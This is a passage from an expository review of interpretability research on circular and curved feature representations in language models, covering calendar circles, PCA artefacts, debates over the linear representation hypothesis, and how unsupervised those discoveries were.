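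Storan and colleagues also looked for the sphere in word counts. This evidence is weaker. They tested 24 astronomy books for a link between word associations and the real positions of stars, and used the four that passed at the 5 per cent level, though about one would pass by chance. Stars in those four books had an average cosine similarity of 0.55 with their true positions, compared with 0.22 when the labels were shuffled. The Wikipedia sample had 130 times as many words but showed no link, so the geometry depends on the kind of text as well as the amount. They acknowledge that many families of words will have no such symmetry.

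### Distance along the curve

The months appear in order around the circle, but this doesn't show whether the distances between their vectors are meaningful. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, treat a feature as a set of values with a distance between them, such as dates separated by a number of days. They assume that for nearby values, the cosine similarity of the vectors is a smooth, decreasing function of the squared distance between the values. From this they prove that lengths along the manifold of vectors are proportional to the corresponding lengths in the set of values.

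The proof mainly uses the fact that two unit vectors with cosine similarity $g(d^2)$ are a squared distance of $2 - 2g(d^2)$ apart, which is about $-2g'(0)\,d^2$ for small $d$. Every small step along the curve is therefore $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times as long as the matching step in the concept, and so is any path made of such steps. Distances measured along the curve thus stay proportional to distances in the concept, even if the curve bends through many dimensions.

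Modell and colleagues tested this on the cluster of twentieth-century years that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2. The years were in almost perfect order along a curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were further apart than early ones. Distances fitted well (a correlation of 0.99) once they replaced each year with the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2. They chose this scale after the ordinary one failed, so it needs a test on another model. The fit also suggests that the symmetry for years in GPT-2 may hold on a logarithmic scale rather than the ordinary one that Karkada and colleagues used for Wikipedia.

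The two theories also differ about very small steps. If similarity fades exponentially, the squared distance between nearby points grows in proportion to the time interval, so quadrupling the interval only about doubles the distance. Modell and colleagues instead assume that the squared distance grows with the square of the interval. Keeping only the slowest waves removes this conflict because it makes the curve smooth. That may be why Modell and colleagues had to reduce OpenAI's text embeddings to a few principal components before calendar dates showed the expected distances.

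They also replotted the circles of days and months from Mistral 7B, after scaling each vector to length 1. In three dimensions, both loops bend up and down, as the second pair of waves would produce. The original flat plots did not show this bending.

### What this means for the calendar circles

A circle can arise from the statistics of text even if the model never calculates with it. Word embeddings are the clearest case, because they contain the circle but have no mechanism for using it. GPT-2 is consistent with this, since it has the circles but fails at calendar arithmetic. Gupta and colleagues likewise warn against inferring a computation from a shape. A larger model could still use a circle that arose this way, because later layers could come to rely on it during training, and only interventions can show whether they do.

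A table of how often the twelve months appear together in any large body of ordinary text would have been enough to predict the circle, without a sparse autoencoder. Researchers had known since 2014 that word2vec is closely related to such tables, so they could have made the prediction a decade before the discovery, rather than almost two years after it.

Counting words can show that a chosen family of words has a symmetry, but someone would still have had to think of the months. A search through an SAE dictionary can in principle find a family that nobody had chosen. Engels had too few known shapes to judge new search methods, and word counts could supply a longer list of shapes that a good search ought to recover. The counts would not show at which layer a shape appears or how an SAE divides it among latents.

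### Arcs and waves that PCA produces by itself

Statisticians have known for decades that PCA and related methods turn ordered data into curves. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, analysed 669 votes in the US House of Representatives and found that the politicians formed two horseshoes, one for each party. They argue that the politicians lie along a line from left to right, but the data measure only small differences well. Any two politicians who are far apart look about equally different, whatever the distance between them, so the line bends. Ecologists and archaeologists had already found the same shape in their own data.

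Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, used circulant matrices to prove that even a long random walk in many dimensions traces a smooth curve made of two cosine waves when plotted on any two principal components. The first component holds about 60 per cent of the variance. In neuroscience, *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* describes a similar problem. When many neurons carry one bell-shaped signal at slightly different times, PCA returns extra wave-like components that correspond to no further signal. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, say that in such cases PCA can "produce hallucinated structure".

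This objection applies most strongly to the curves for years. Any sequence in which nearby items are similar and distant ones are not would give much the same picture, so the match between predicted and observed waves, which Karkada and colleagues present as support for their theory, is weak evidence for it. The "circle" of twentieth-century years in GPT-2 is probably a horseshoe, since 1999 has no special connection with 1900. The ripples in Haiku's counting curve are also weak evidence of anything beyond similarity between nearby counts. Gurnee and colleagues in effect point this out by reproducing the ripples in a toy model.

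A clean circle of months can also mislead. In the worked example, PCA produces a perfect circle, but its plane accounts for only 37 per cent of the variance. If the association between neighbouring months were 0.01 instead of 0.5, the twelve vectors would be almost orthogonal, and PCA would still produce a perfect circle, with about 19 per cent of the variance. One direction per month would then be the better description. In practice, noise would blur such a faint pattern, but a plot of a circle should always include the share of variance it accounts for.

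Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, took twelve month latents from an SAE with 131,072 latents, trained on one of Google's text-embedding models, and recorded how active each was on the 366 dates of a leap year. They then ran PCA on the activations alone, ignoring the decoder vectors, which amounts to giving each latent its own perpendicular axis. The dates still formed a curve. Overlapping activity in twelve ordinary one-directional features can therefore be enough to produce such a shape.

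Other evidence for the circle does not depend on PCA. PCA turns an open sequence into an arc whose two ends are far apart, so it cannot by itself join December to January. The loop closes because those two months are similar, as the raw word counts and the table of dot products between the month vectors show. The main form of the objection also does not apply to the interventions by Engels and colleagues, because a misleading plot could not have made the models' answers change as predicted.

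## What the circles changed in the linear representation hypothesis

Engels and colleagues first called their paper *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. The title started a discussion about the word "linear", because a circle of weekdays is linear in some senses and not in others. They later changed the title to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* and explained in a footnote that the circles lie in a linear subspace with more than one dimension.

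Any seven vectors fit into a subspace of at most seven dimensions, so the weekdays would lie in a linear subspace anyway. They are unusual because two dimensions are almost enough for them. The new title limits the claim to the number of dimensions, meaning that the model does not represent the day as a strength along a single direction. It no longer suggests that the circles contradict the other half of the hypothesis, that features add together.

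### Olah's definition of linearity

Anthropic's Chris Olah, who had co-written the 2022 definition, replied to the paper in July 2024. Olah agreed that the old definition had run two claims together, and proposed using "linear" only for the claim about how features combine, however many dimensions each one has. On this definition, a representation is linear if it meets two conditions:

1. *Composition as addition*: when several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their vectors.
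2. *Intensity as scaling*: when a feature becomes more intense, its vector grows longer without changing direction.

A circle can meet both conditions. It meets the first if its plane is orthogonal to the other features, or almost orthogonal under superposition. The second requires every point on the circle to be part of a ray that starts at zero. Moving along Monday's ray changes how strongly the model represents Monday, and only a change of angle can turn Monday into Tuesday. As the intensity falls, the whole circle shrinks to a point, which a constant bias may shift away from the origin. The idealised cone of calendar latents in GPT-2 has this form.

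The scaling condition is harder for some one-dimensional features to meet than for circles, although Olah does not discuss this. Engels and colleagues give the example of a one-dimensional feature that maps the token "7" to 7 and "14" to 14. If the model stored numbers that way, doubling the vector for 7 would give the vector for 14, so the vector's length would determine which number it represents rather than how strongly the model represents it. The number line counts as linear only if it is treated as a single feature, size, which 14 has more of than 7.

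Olah also considered a third condition, that a weighted sum should measure a feature's intensity with little noise, but was not confident that it belonged in the definition. A flat circle centred on zero would not meet this condition. Any weighted sum that is positive for Monday is negative for the days on the opposite side of the circle, so no weighted sum can measure intensity for all seven days. A cone does meet it, because the weighted sum along its axis grows with intensity and is the same for every day.

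### Why most interpretability work survives

Olah regards addition and scaling as much deeper properties than one-dimensionality. If some features have several dimensions, most mechanistic interpretability work can adapt with little change, and some may even get easier. If features did not add and scale, researchers would have to rethink even basic matters, such as how to interpret a model's weights.

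A neuron's weighted sum of an activation vector equals its weighted sum of the weekday part plus its weighted sum of everything else. A researcher can therefore work out how the weekday affects that sum without knowing what else the vector contains. This holds whether the weekday part lies along a line or in a plane.

Most of the older evidence for the linear representation hypothesis came from experiments that either read a property from the activation vector with a linear probe or added a vector to change the model's behaviour. The reversal over the Othello network is also evidence of this kind. Olah argues that these results were always about addition and scaling. Someone who probes for one chosen property, such as the text being about Monday, is looking for one ray, and a ray has a direction even if it is part of a circle.

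This defence works better for probes than for steering. On a flat circle of days, adding Tuesday's vector to Monday's at equal strength gives a vector pointing halfway between the two. Adding it at ten times the strength turns the vector through 47 of the 51 degrees between the days, but makes it more than ten times the normal length. Getting an ordinary Tuesday requires removing Monday's vector as well as adding Tuesday's, as Engels and colleagues did in their interventions. A researcher who thought the days were seven unrelated directions would have no reason to expect this.

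### Small components that may not be noise

Olah also warned against dismissing the later principal components as noise when a feature manifold looks clean in a plot of the first few. Neighbouring points on the manifold are nearly parallel, but the model may still need to distinguish them, so it may bend the manifold through more dimensions than its basic shape requires. Those extra dimensions may be essential for putting the points at the right distances.

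For example, neighbouring weekdays on a flat ring have a cosine similarity of 0.62. If the model adds a second pair of coordinates that goes round twice a week, with a quarter of the first pair's variance, that similarity falls to 0.45. A plot of the first pair alone would still look the same.

The extra pair of coordinates also helps when a vector has to hold two days at once. On the flat ring, Tuesday plus Thursday equals Wednesday at 1.25 times its normal strength, so the two cases differ only in length. In the second pair, the sum points away from Wednesday, which a later layer could use to tell the cases apart.

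Later studies found bending of this kind in Haiku's counting curve and in Mistral 7B's loops of days and months. Models don't seem to need the bending for the weekday task, since Engels and colleagues could change the answer by inserting a point in the circle's plane alone. But each of their prompts named only one day, so they did not test prompts that name more than one, where a flat ring is most likely to fail.

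### Mendel's argument from the order of the days

Olah's two conditions allow the days to form a circle, but they do not explain why Tuesday is next to Monday. Jake Mendel, then at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued in 2024 that the theory of superposition does not explain it either.

Mendel's test for understanding an activation space is whether one person can explain it well enough for another to build a working copy. If SAEs were perfect, the first person could describe every feature in words, say when each is active, and add that the feature directions are a random set of almost orthogonal vectors. Mendel argues that a copy built from this description would be worse than the original, because the positions of the directions carry information that the description leaves out. If superposition were the whole story, the copy would be just as good. Mendel counts sending the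 SAE's decoder vectors as cheating, because nobody understands a giant table of numbers and sending the model's own weights would work just as well.

Mendel's main example is the calendar circles. On this view, the important finding is that the weekday directions are in order, rather than that they are similar or share a subspace. The superposition hypothesis treats overlap between directions only as interference. If the days are evenly spaced on a ring, each day has the same total overlap with the other six in any order. All 360 possible orders are therefore equally good by that standard, and the theory doesn't explain why the calendar's order would be preferred.

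Mendel gave two further pieces of evidence. Two-dimensional maps of SAE latents contain many meaningful neighbourhoods, but they should look random if the descriptions of the latents captured everything. Feature splitting also shows that a latent's position is closely related to its meaning.

In the discussion that followed, one reader objected that the correlations between features already contain this structure. The correlations between every pair of features are enough to reconstruct the whole arrangement, except for an overall rotation. Mendel had anticipated something like this objection, but was unsure whether a large table of correlations counts as understanding. Another reader thought that allowing such a table conceded the argument, since the table is nearly equivalent to the directions themselves.

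Whether the reply is right depends on what "correlation" means. If it means the cosine similarity of two directions, the reply is correct but doesn't explain the ring. The 21 pairwise similarities between the seven days are enough to reconstruct the ring because they describe the same arrangement, but they don't explain why Monday is more similar to Tuesday than to Thursday.

If the reply refers to how often two features are active on the same token, it could be a real explanation, but it does not fit the months in GPT-2. The month latents hardly ever fire together, so their co-firing rates give almost no information about which months are neighbours.

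The order does appear in a different set of statistics, the counts of nearby words from which Karkada and colleagues later derived the circle of months. This partly meets Mendel's standard. Someone told that the association between two months weakens as they get further apart, with December next to January, could place all twelve directions without seeing a decoder matrix. But the derivation is for word embeddings, not transformers, and most of the structure in a dictionary has no such explanation.

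Mendel saw three ways the theory might develop. Researchers might end up with a separate explanation for each shape, add a general theory of arrangement to superposition, or replace superposition altogether. Mendel gave the last option substantial probability and supported it with a thought experiment. In a space where the distance between two sentences always equals the difference in their meaning, sentences about blue boats would be close to sentences about other boats and to sentences about other blue things. An SAE might find such clusters well, but they would result from how the space was organised and would not be its basic parts.

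### One circle or several directions

One could defend one-dimensional features by treating the circle of days as a cosine feature and a sine feature that happen to be active together, since any plane has a basis of two directions. Olah accepts that any multidimensional feature can probably be described as a collection of one-dimensional ones, and likens a linear multidimensional feature to an infinite, continuous collection of them, with one ray for each point.

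It is hard to decide which directions to use. If no basis is *privileged*, meaning more natural than the others, nothing in the model determines the axes and the researcher has to choose them. If the cosine axis runs through Monday, then Monday scores 1, Tuesday and Sunday 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday −0.22, and Thursday and Friday −0.90. It is hard to say what property of a day these scores measure. Turning both axes by 20 degrees gives a new pair of features that describes the model equally well and is no easier to name. The formal definition of irreducibility also considers every possible rotation.

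Seven one-dimensional features, one for each day, are a reasonable description of the weekdays, probably better than a cosine and a sine. The choice of directions is less arbitrary, and it fits the seven separate clusters of weekday vectors in Llama 3.1 8B and the seven single-day latents in GPT-2's largest dictionary.

A list of seven directions, one for each day of the week, leaves out that they share a plane, that they are in calendar order, and that adding Tuesday to Thursday produces something like Wednesday. One can keep one-dimensional features by adding these facts to the list, but then the disagreement is largely about how to describe the same structure. Gurnee and colleagues reached a similar view of Haiku's character counts, treating the latents and the curve as two descriptions of one object.

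### The test of continuity

Olah suggested a way to tell when the multidimensional description is more natural. If a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence that the representation is continuous, and so that it is a single feature rather than several that occur together.

One example is the test with "very early" and "very late" days in Mistral 7B. Engels and colleagues' definition does not require continuity, but they noted that filling the gaps between the days would lower the mixture index and make the circle more convincing as a representation of time. They chose the plane using only the plain day names and then projected the longer phrases onto it, so the new phrases could not affect the choice. They reported similar results with "morning" and "evening", although the captions for the two versions of the test disagree.

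The version of the paper that describes the test cites Olah's note, so the test cannot safely count as independent support for the criterion. It could if Engels and colleagues had run the test before Olah proposed the criterion.

A more serious difficulty is that a plot of the plane cannot show whether a point between two days represents a time between them or a bit of both days. Suppose a model has separate features for Tuesday and Wednesday and activates each at half strength. The result lies halfway along the straight line between them, at 90 per cent of the circle's radius and at exactly the angle where a model that represented time continuously would put midnight. This point and the midnight point are on the same ray, so under Olah's scaling condition they differ only in intensity.

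To tell whether the weekdays form one continuous feature, one has to look at what the model does with a point on the ring, and Engels and colleagues only plotted the points. Gupta and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and found that a day's position along the ring hardly affected the hour the model predicted. The weekdays there look more like seven features arranged in a ring than like one continuous feature. Mistral 7B could differ, but the plot is not enough to show that it does.

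Haiku's character counts are a better example of a continuous feature, because the boundary heads rotate the whole curve at once. Olah's criterion therefore supports the multidimensional description more clearly for this feature, found in 2025, than for the circles that prompted it. Olah was "not at all confident" that any of these definitions would last.

### Manifolds as the unit of interpretation

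By 2026 some researchers had gone well beyond Olah's position. Bhalla and colleagues argue that interpretability should use curved shapes (manifolds) as its basic units rather than individual directions. They also treat the distance between two points on a manifold as meaningful, which the linear representation hypothesis does not, because it focuses on directions.

Their model of activation vectors, the additive mixture of manifolds, keeps the first of Olah's conditions but does not require the second. A manifold in their model need not consist of rays, so changing a feature's strength could bend the shape instead of only enlarging it. If real features behaved that way, the representation would not be linear even in Olah's broad sense. The calendar circles give no sign of this, since their points in GPT-2 fit a cone fairly well.

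Bhalla and colleagues found direct evidence by giving Llama 3.1 8B labelled prompts. In PCA plots of the activation vectors, ages, temperatures and days formed smooth shapes, and colours formed a bowl, with hue varying around it and lightness along another dimension. When they gradually moved activation vectors from the average for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output changed smoothly. This also happened when the model named a colour from its hex code or described a temperature in words.

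The smooth response does not show that the model uses the curve, because blending two unrelated directions can also shift probability gradually from one answer to the other. It is still informative, since Gupta and colleagues saw the same model's output change in steps when they moved a weekday at layer 2. A stronger test would check whether a path along the curve passes through the values in between while a straight path between the same two points does not.

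Another weakness of the plots is that Bhalla and colleagues chose concepts that could be expected to vary continuously, and PCA tends to turn any ordered sequence into an arc. The examples show that several such concepts have curved representations, but they do not justify calling manifolds "ubiquitous". The 2024 search, which did not choose its concepts in advance, found only five circles, but it could have missed many others. Neither result therefore gives a good estimate of how common these shapes are.

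The strongest practical argument for the new unit is that it could explain three familiar complaints about SAEs:

- *Dictionaries differ between training runs.* There are many equally good ways to divide a curve among latents, so two SAEs can disagree about the pieces while representing the same shape.
- *Steering with a single latent often works badly.* If a latent covers one patch of a curve, turning it up pushes the activation vector off the curve instead of along it.
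- *Automated explanations of latents are often poor.* A latent that covers part of a curve may make sense only alongside its neighbours, and an explanation of it in isolation may be misleading.

Each explanation is plausible for a curved feature, but none applies to a feature that is simply on or off, such as the text being in Arabic. How far they account for the complaints therefore depends on how much of a model's representation is curved.

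An SAE that reconstructs activation vectors well must have preserved their geometry, but that geometry ends up scattered over many latents, a problem Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. They do not conclude from this that SAEs have failed. Directions remain the more practical unit for now, because current SAEs learn one direction per latent and their training does nothing to keep the parts of a shape together. In a footnote, Bhalla and colleagues write that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope". They have seen low-dimensional shapes that look curved, but whether these meet the strict mathematical definition is an open problem.

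## How much of the discovery was unsupervised

The abstract of the first version of the 2024 paper described the calendar circles as "auto-discovered", and Engels and colleagues call their clustering method unsupervised. Whether the discovery itself was unsupervised depends on which of three questions one is asking:

1. Did the algorithm use labels, such as a list of the days of the week?
2. Did people choose which of its results counted as interesting?
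3. Did the researchers expect to find circles?

The algorithm used no labels, but people selected the results. The researchers also had good reason to expect circles somewhere, though not for any particular concept.

### The case for a discovery

The SAEs learned from ordinary text, and the clustering used only the angles between decoder vectors. Nothing in either step marked "Monday" as a day or put it before "Tuesday". The clustering also grouped the days together, whereas someone who tests a list of prompts has to think of the group first.

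Choosing a flattering plot could not easily have produced the calendar order. For each GPT-2 cluster, Engels and colleagues looked at four principal components, which form six possible pairs. If the days were in random order around a ring in every pair, the chance of seeing the calendar order at least once would be no more than 6 in 360, or one in 60. For the months it would be about one in three million. (These figures are not in the paper.)

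The separability and mixture indices use no information about calendars, and they ranked all three GPT-2 circles in the top 28 of 1,000 clusters. People chose the planes shown in the paper's plots, but that choice did not affect the ranking, because Engels and colleagues averaged the indices over components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5. The calendar clusters ranked highly even though this average included planes that do not show the circle well.

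The finding was also new. In the first version of the paper, Engels and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, they were the first to find an emergent circular representation in a large language model. That claim is slightly too broad, given earlier work.

### Circles before May 2024

Researchers had already found circles in much smaller networks. As Engels and colleagues recount, Ziming Liu and co-workers found in 2022 that networks trained on modular addition arrange the numbers in circles if they learn to generalise. In 2023 Neel Nanda and co-workers showed that such a network adds with the clock algorithm, and another team described the pizza algorithm. But these networks had learned only modular arithmetic, so it was unclear whether a model trained on general text would form circles too.

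A circular representation can also form without arithmetic. Karkada and colleagues cite 2019 work by Andrew Saxe and co-workers, who trained a linear network on artificial data with a repeating, ring-like structure and found that its internal representation was circular.

Earlier work on GPT-2 had also provided a hint. The model adds a learned vector for each position in the text to the token's embedding, which gives later layers information about word order. Adam Yedidia reported in 2023 that these position vectors form a helix, which looks like a circle when viewed along its axis. So one of the two models in the 2024 search was already known to contain something circular, although it represented a token's place in the text rather than a concept such as Monday. The first version of the 2024 paper did not discuss the helix among related work, but the published version cites it. Gurnee and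 colleagues count the helix among the earliest observations of the rippled shape they later found in Haiku.

Also in 2023, Rhys Gould and co-workers studied how language models increment numbers. They found features that each respond to all numbers equal modulo 10, such as 3, 13 and 23. With hindsight, ten such features could be parts of a circle of period 10, like the one later found in GPT-J, but at the time they could equally have been ten unrelated directions.

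Bricken and colleagues had speculated that some features might be manifolds, an idea that the first version of the 2024 paper describes as the closest to its own. By May 2024, the circle was a familiar shape and curved features in language models were a recognised possibility, but nobody seems to have shown a circle for an ordinary concept in a model trained on general text.

The people who ran the search knew the earlier work well. Michaud and Max Tegmark, two of the five authors, had co-written the 2022 study of circles, and Tegmark had co-written the one on the pizza algorithm. Both had also worked with a third author, Isaac Liao, on a study that found lattices in small networks. The introduction to the paper's first version presents the search as a bridge between multidimensional representations in toy models and one-dimensional ones in large models.

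This background also shaped the method. Engels and colleagues tested it on artificial circles, a choice they say was inspired by modular addition networks. For the last step, they suggest inspecting the plots for "known irreducible multi-dimensional structures", and give circles as the example. They were therefore looking for shapes like circles, even if they did not know that the days and months would form them.

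### The streetlight objection

The streetlight effect is the tendency to search where it is easiest to see. In Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, Mendel gave two reasons to suspect that it influenced the discovery of circular features. A circle fits in a plane, so it is very easy to see in a plot, and researchers who knew about modular addition networks were primed to notice circles.

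Mendel raised the objection as part of an argument that the circles are "the rule not the exception". If researchers have mostly found structure where it is easy to see, they have probably missed a lot more. Mendel thought it more natural to assume that structure of this kind is everywhere than that a model consists of superposition "plus an occasional circle".

The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat the search as an unbiased survey of what GPT-2 and Mistral 7B contain, but it gives no reason to doubt that the days of the week lie on a circle.

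A reader of Mendel's post replied that circles would probably turn up in many places whether or not anyone was looking for them, because they are essentially the only non-trivial way to represent modular addition. To see why, suppose that a model moves from any day to the next by multiplying the day's vector by a fixed matrix $A$. Seven steps lead back to the same day, so

$$A^7 v = v$$

for the vector $v$ of every day. If the days all lay on one line through the origin, $A$ would act on them as a single number $a$ with $a^7 = 1$. The only real solution is $a = 1$, which leaves Monday at Monday. In a plane, a rotation by one-seventh of a turn works, and so does a rotation by two- or three-sevenths. Apart from reversing the direction or stretching the circle into an ellipse, there are no other solutions in a plane.

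This explains why cyclic addition leads to a circle, but something else must explain why the days follow calendar order around it. A rotation by two-sevenths of a turn represents adding a day just as well, but it puts the days around the circle in the order Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday.

The argument also assumes that the model adds by rotating the circle. GPT-2 has the circles but cannot do the addition, and Llama 3.1 8B adds months with its number circles instead. The argument is more convincing if the symmetry comes from word statistics, as Karkada and colleagues argue, because word statistics also explain the calendar order. In either version, circles are a natural result for cyclic concepts, whether or not researchers expected to find them.

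The reply does not address the other half of the objection, that flat shapes are easy to see. Few concepts are cyclic, so even if every cyclic concept forms a circle, that is little evidence about the shapes of other concepts. In answer to Mendel, Michaud said that interesting geometry did not seem to be everywhere, since most of the inspected clusters showed none. But the search used flat plots, so it cannot settle how common the shapes are that such plots don't show.

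Flat plots can also show a ring where there is none. Four independent yes-or-no features have 16 combinations, which form the corners of a four-dimensional cube. From one angle, the corners look like two octagons, one inside the other, which someone could mistake for two rings in the data. This is much less of a worry for the calendar circles, because a misleading angle would be unlikely to put the months in order.

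In a later review of Mendel's post, Scherlis listed circles among the "widely-known and easily demonstrated" properties of SAE features. That was true by then, but it is weak evidence of what people expected in May 2024.

### Where people made the choices

People used their knowledge of the calendar when they looked at the plots, where each point was coloured by the token that had produced it. Without the colours, the days cluster would have been a ring of seven clumps, and nobody could have said that it was in order. The general index cannot replace that judgement, because if all seven days were equally common, a ring with the days in a scrambled order would get the same score as one in calendar order.

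The paper's pseudocode ends with an automatic test for irreducibility, so people would not be needed until the very end. In practice, Engels and colleagues first picked out the GPT-2 circles by eye, and they added the ranking of real clusters only in the published version of the paper.

The team also chose the method partly by its results, keeping cosine similarity after Jaccard similarity gave no interesting clusters. This is normal in exploratory research, but it means human judgement influenced the clustering as well as the inspection.

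For the interventions in Mistral 7B, people also had to select the plane of the circle and use labels to locate each day in it. Labels are hard to avoid here, because an experimenter can't turn Monday into Friday without knowing where Friday lies in that plane.

Engels and colleagues found the same circle with a much simpler method, PCA on the weekday prompts, which needs no dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues found a circle the same way in Llama 3.1 8B, using 420 prompts that combined a time with a day of the week.

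PCA works well here because the researchers wrote prompts in which the day was one of the few things that changed. Even then it can fail, as it did at first for the circle of answers. PCA also doesn't help choose the concept. In principle, anyone interested in modular addition could have chosen the days of the week without the dictionary, since they are an obvious example. But no earlier report of the circle seems to exist, even though PCA and language models had both been available for years.

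### Starting with a shape instead

One can also do the reverse, and begin with a concept and a list of shapes it might have. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, set out to confirm that calendar dates form a circle. They wrote prompts about three people and their birthdays, took the activation vectors at the end of the dates, and used labels throughout:

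1. Give each date a number from 0 for 1 January to 1 for 31 December.
2. Choose a shape and work out the ideal distance between every two dates on it.
3. Find the linear map that brings the distances between the activation vectors closest to the ideal ones.
4. Apply the map to examples left out of step 3 and measure how far the distances are from the ideal. This error is called the *stress*.

For a circle of radius 1, the ideal distance is

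$$d = 2\sin\big(\pi \min(\delta,\ 1-\delta)\big)$$

where δ is the difference between the two dates' numbers. New Year's Eve and New Year's Day have a distance of 0, while the start of January and the start of July have a distance of 2, the full diameter.

Tiblias and colleagues compared seven such shapes, including lines, semicircles and separate clusters. The circle fitted dates best, but separate clusters fitted better than a circle when the prompt asked who was born in a particular season. Adding noise to the subspaces they identified made the models worse at the tasks, while the same noise in random subspaces had almost no effect.

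This approach can favor another shape over the circle, unlike scanning plots for circles. However, different shapes tend to have similar stress scores, so Tiblias and colleagues needed statistical tests to choose between them. With only a few values, such as the seven weekdays, a linear map could also find a circle that is not there, just as a probe could. The method can only test concepts that already have labels.

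### Five cases compared

The later cases differ in how much researchers knew beforehand and in whether a dictionary played any part:

| Case | What researchers expected | What the dictionary contributed | Who recognised the shape | Does a simpler method show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar circles | Multidimensional features of some kind, possibly circles | Grouped the days and the months without labels | People looking at PCA plots | Yes, PCA on prompts about days |
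| Number helices | Probably some periodic structure | Nothing | People looking for repeating patterns in vectors for known numbers | Yes, this was the method used |
| Character counts | At first, a quantity along one direction | Showed which quantities to study | People who noticed latents with overlapping ranges | Yes, PCA on the average vector for each count, once the quantity is known |
| Ising-grouped manifolds | Temperature, colour and political bias, but not measurement uncertainty | Grouped latents that fire together or exclude each other | People looking at the shapes and the texts along them | Yes for temperature and colour; not reported for measurement uncertainty |
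| Circles from word statistics | A circle, because earlier work had found one | Nothing | People who derived the shape and then checked it | Yes, PCA on word embeddings |

In the three cases that used a dictionary, it mainly helped researchers decide what to look at. PCA usually made the shape visible, and a person always had to say what the shape represented.

Over time, researchers had stronger expectations of what they would find. By 2025, when Kantamneni and Tegmark described the number helices, Tegmark had already worked on circles in small networks and language models. Karkada and colleagues name the calendar circles as one of the examples that motivated their theory, so their work mainly explains a circle of months that was already known.

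A dictionary made the clearest practical difference for the character counts in Haiku, where Gurnee and colleagues had made little progress without one. Their first lead came from an attribution graph, a diagram of how latents influence one another and the output on a single prompt. It connected latents for the previous newline to latents that predict the next one. When they examined the attention behind that connection, they found that the most important latent on one side responded to previous lines of 40 to 60 characters, and the most important one on the other side responded to a current count of 35 to 50. Several counting latents were often active at once with different strengths, so the team suspected that they were pieces of a curve.

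From then on, the team relied on labels. They found all ten latents by averaging each latent's activity at every character count, and found the curve in a similar way. Gurnee and colleagues describe dictionaries as an "unsupervised entry point", which fits this history.

Even the task had appeared in an earlier unsupervised search. Michaud and co-workers tried to identify a model's separate skills by grouping predictions that affect its weights in similar ways during training. As Gurnee and colleagues note, predicting newlines in fixed-width text was one of the top 400 groups for a model with only 70 million parameters. The dictionary later helped to explain how a much larger model performs this task.

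Bhalla and colleagues used no labels in their final search for the Ising-grouped manifolds, but they had used labelled data to compare ways of grouping latents. Recovering temperature and colour was a test of the method rather than a discovery, because they already knew both shapes from labelled prompts.

The manifold for measurement uncertainty is the best example of an unexpected find, but it also has the least evidence. Unexpected shapes are harder to test. Researchers can test the days of the week thoroughly because everyone agrees on the days and their order. For a shape nobody expected, they have to work out what it represents and create labelled examples before they can run the same tests. Here they could write pairs of scientific sentences that differ only in how much measurement error they describe, check whether PCA shows the same shape, and move activation vectors along it to see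 whether the model's description of the error changes.
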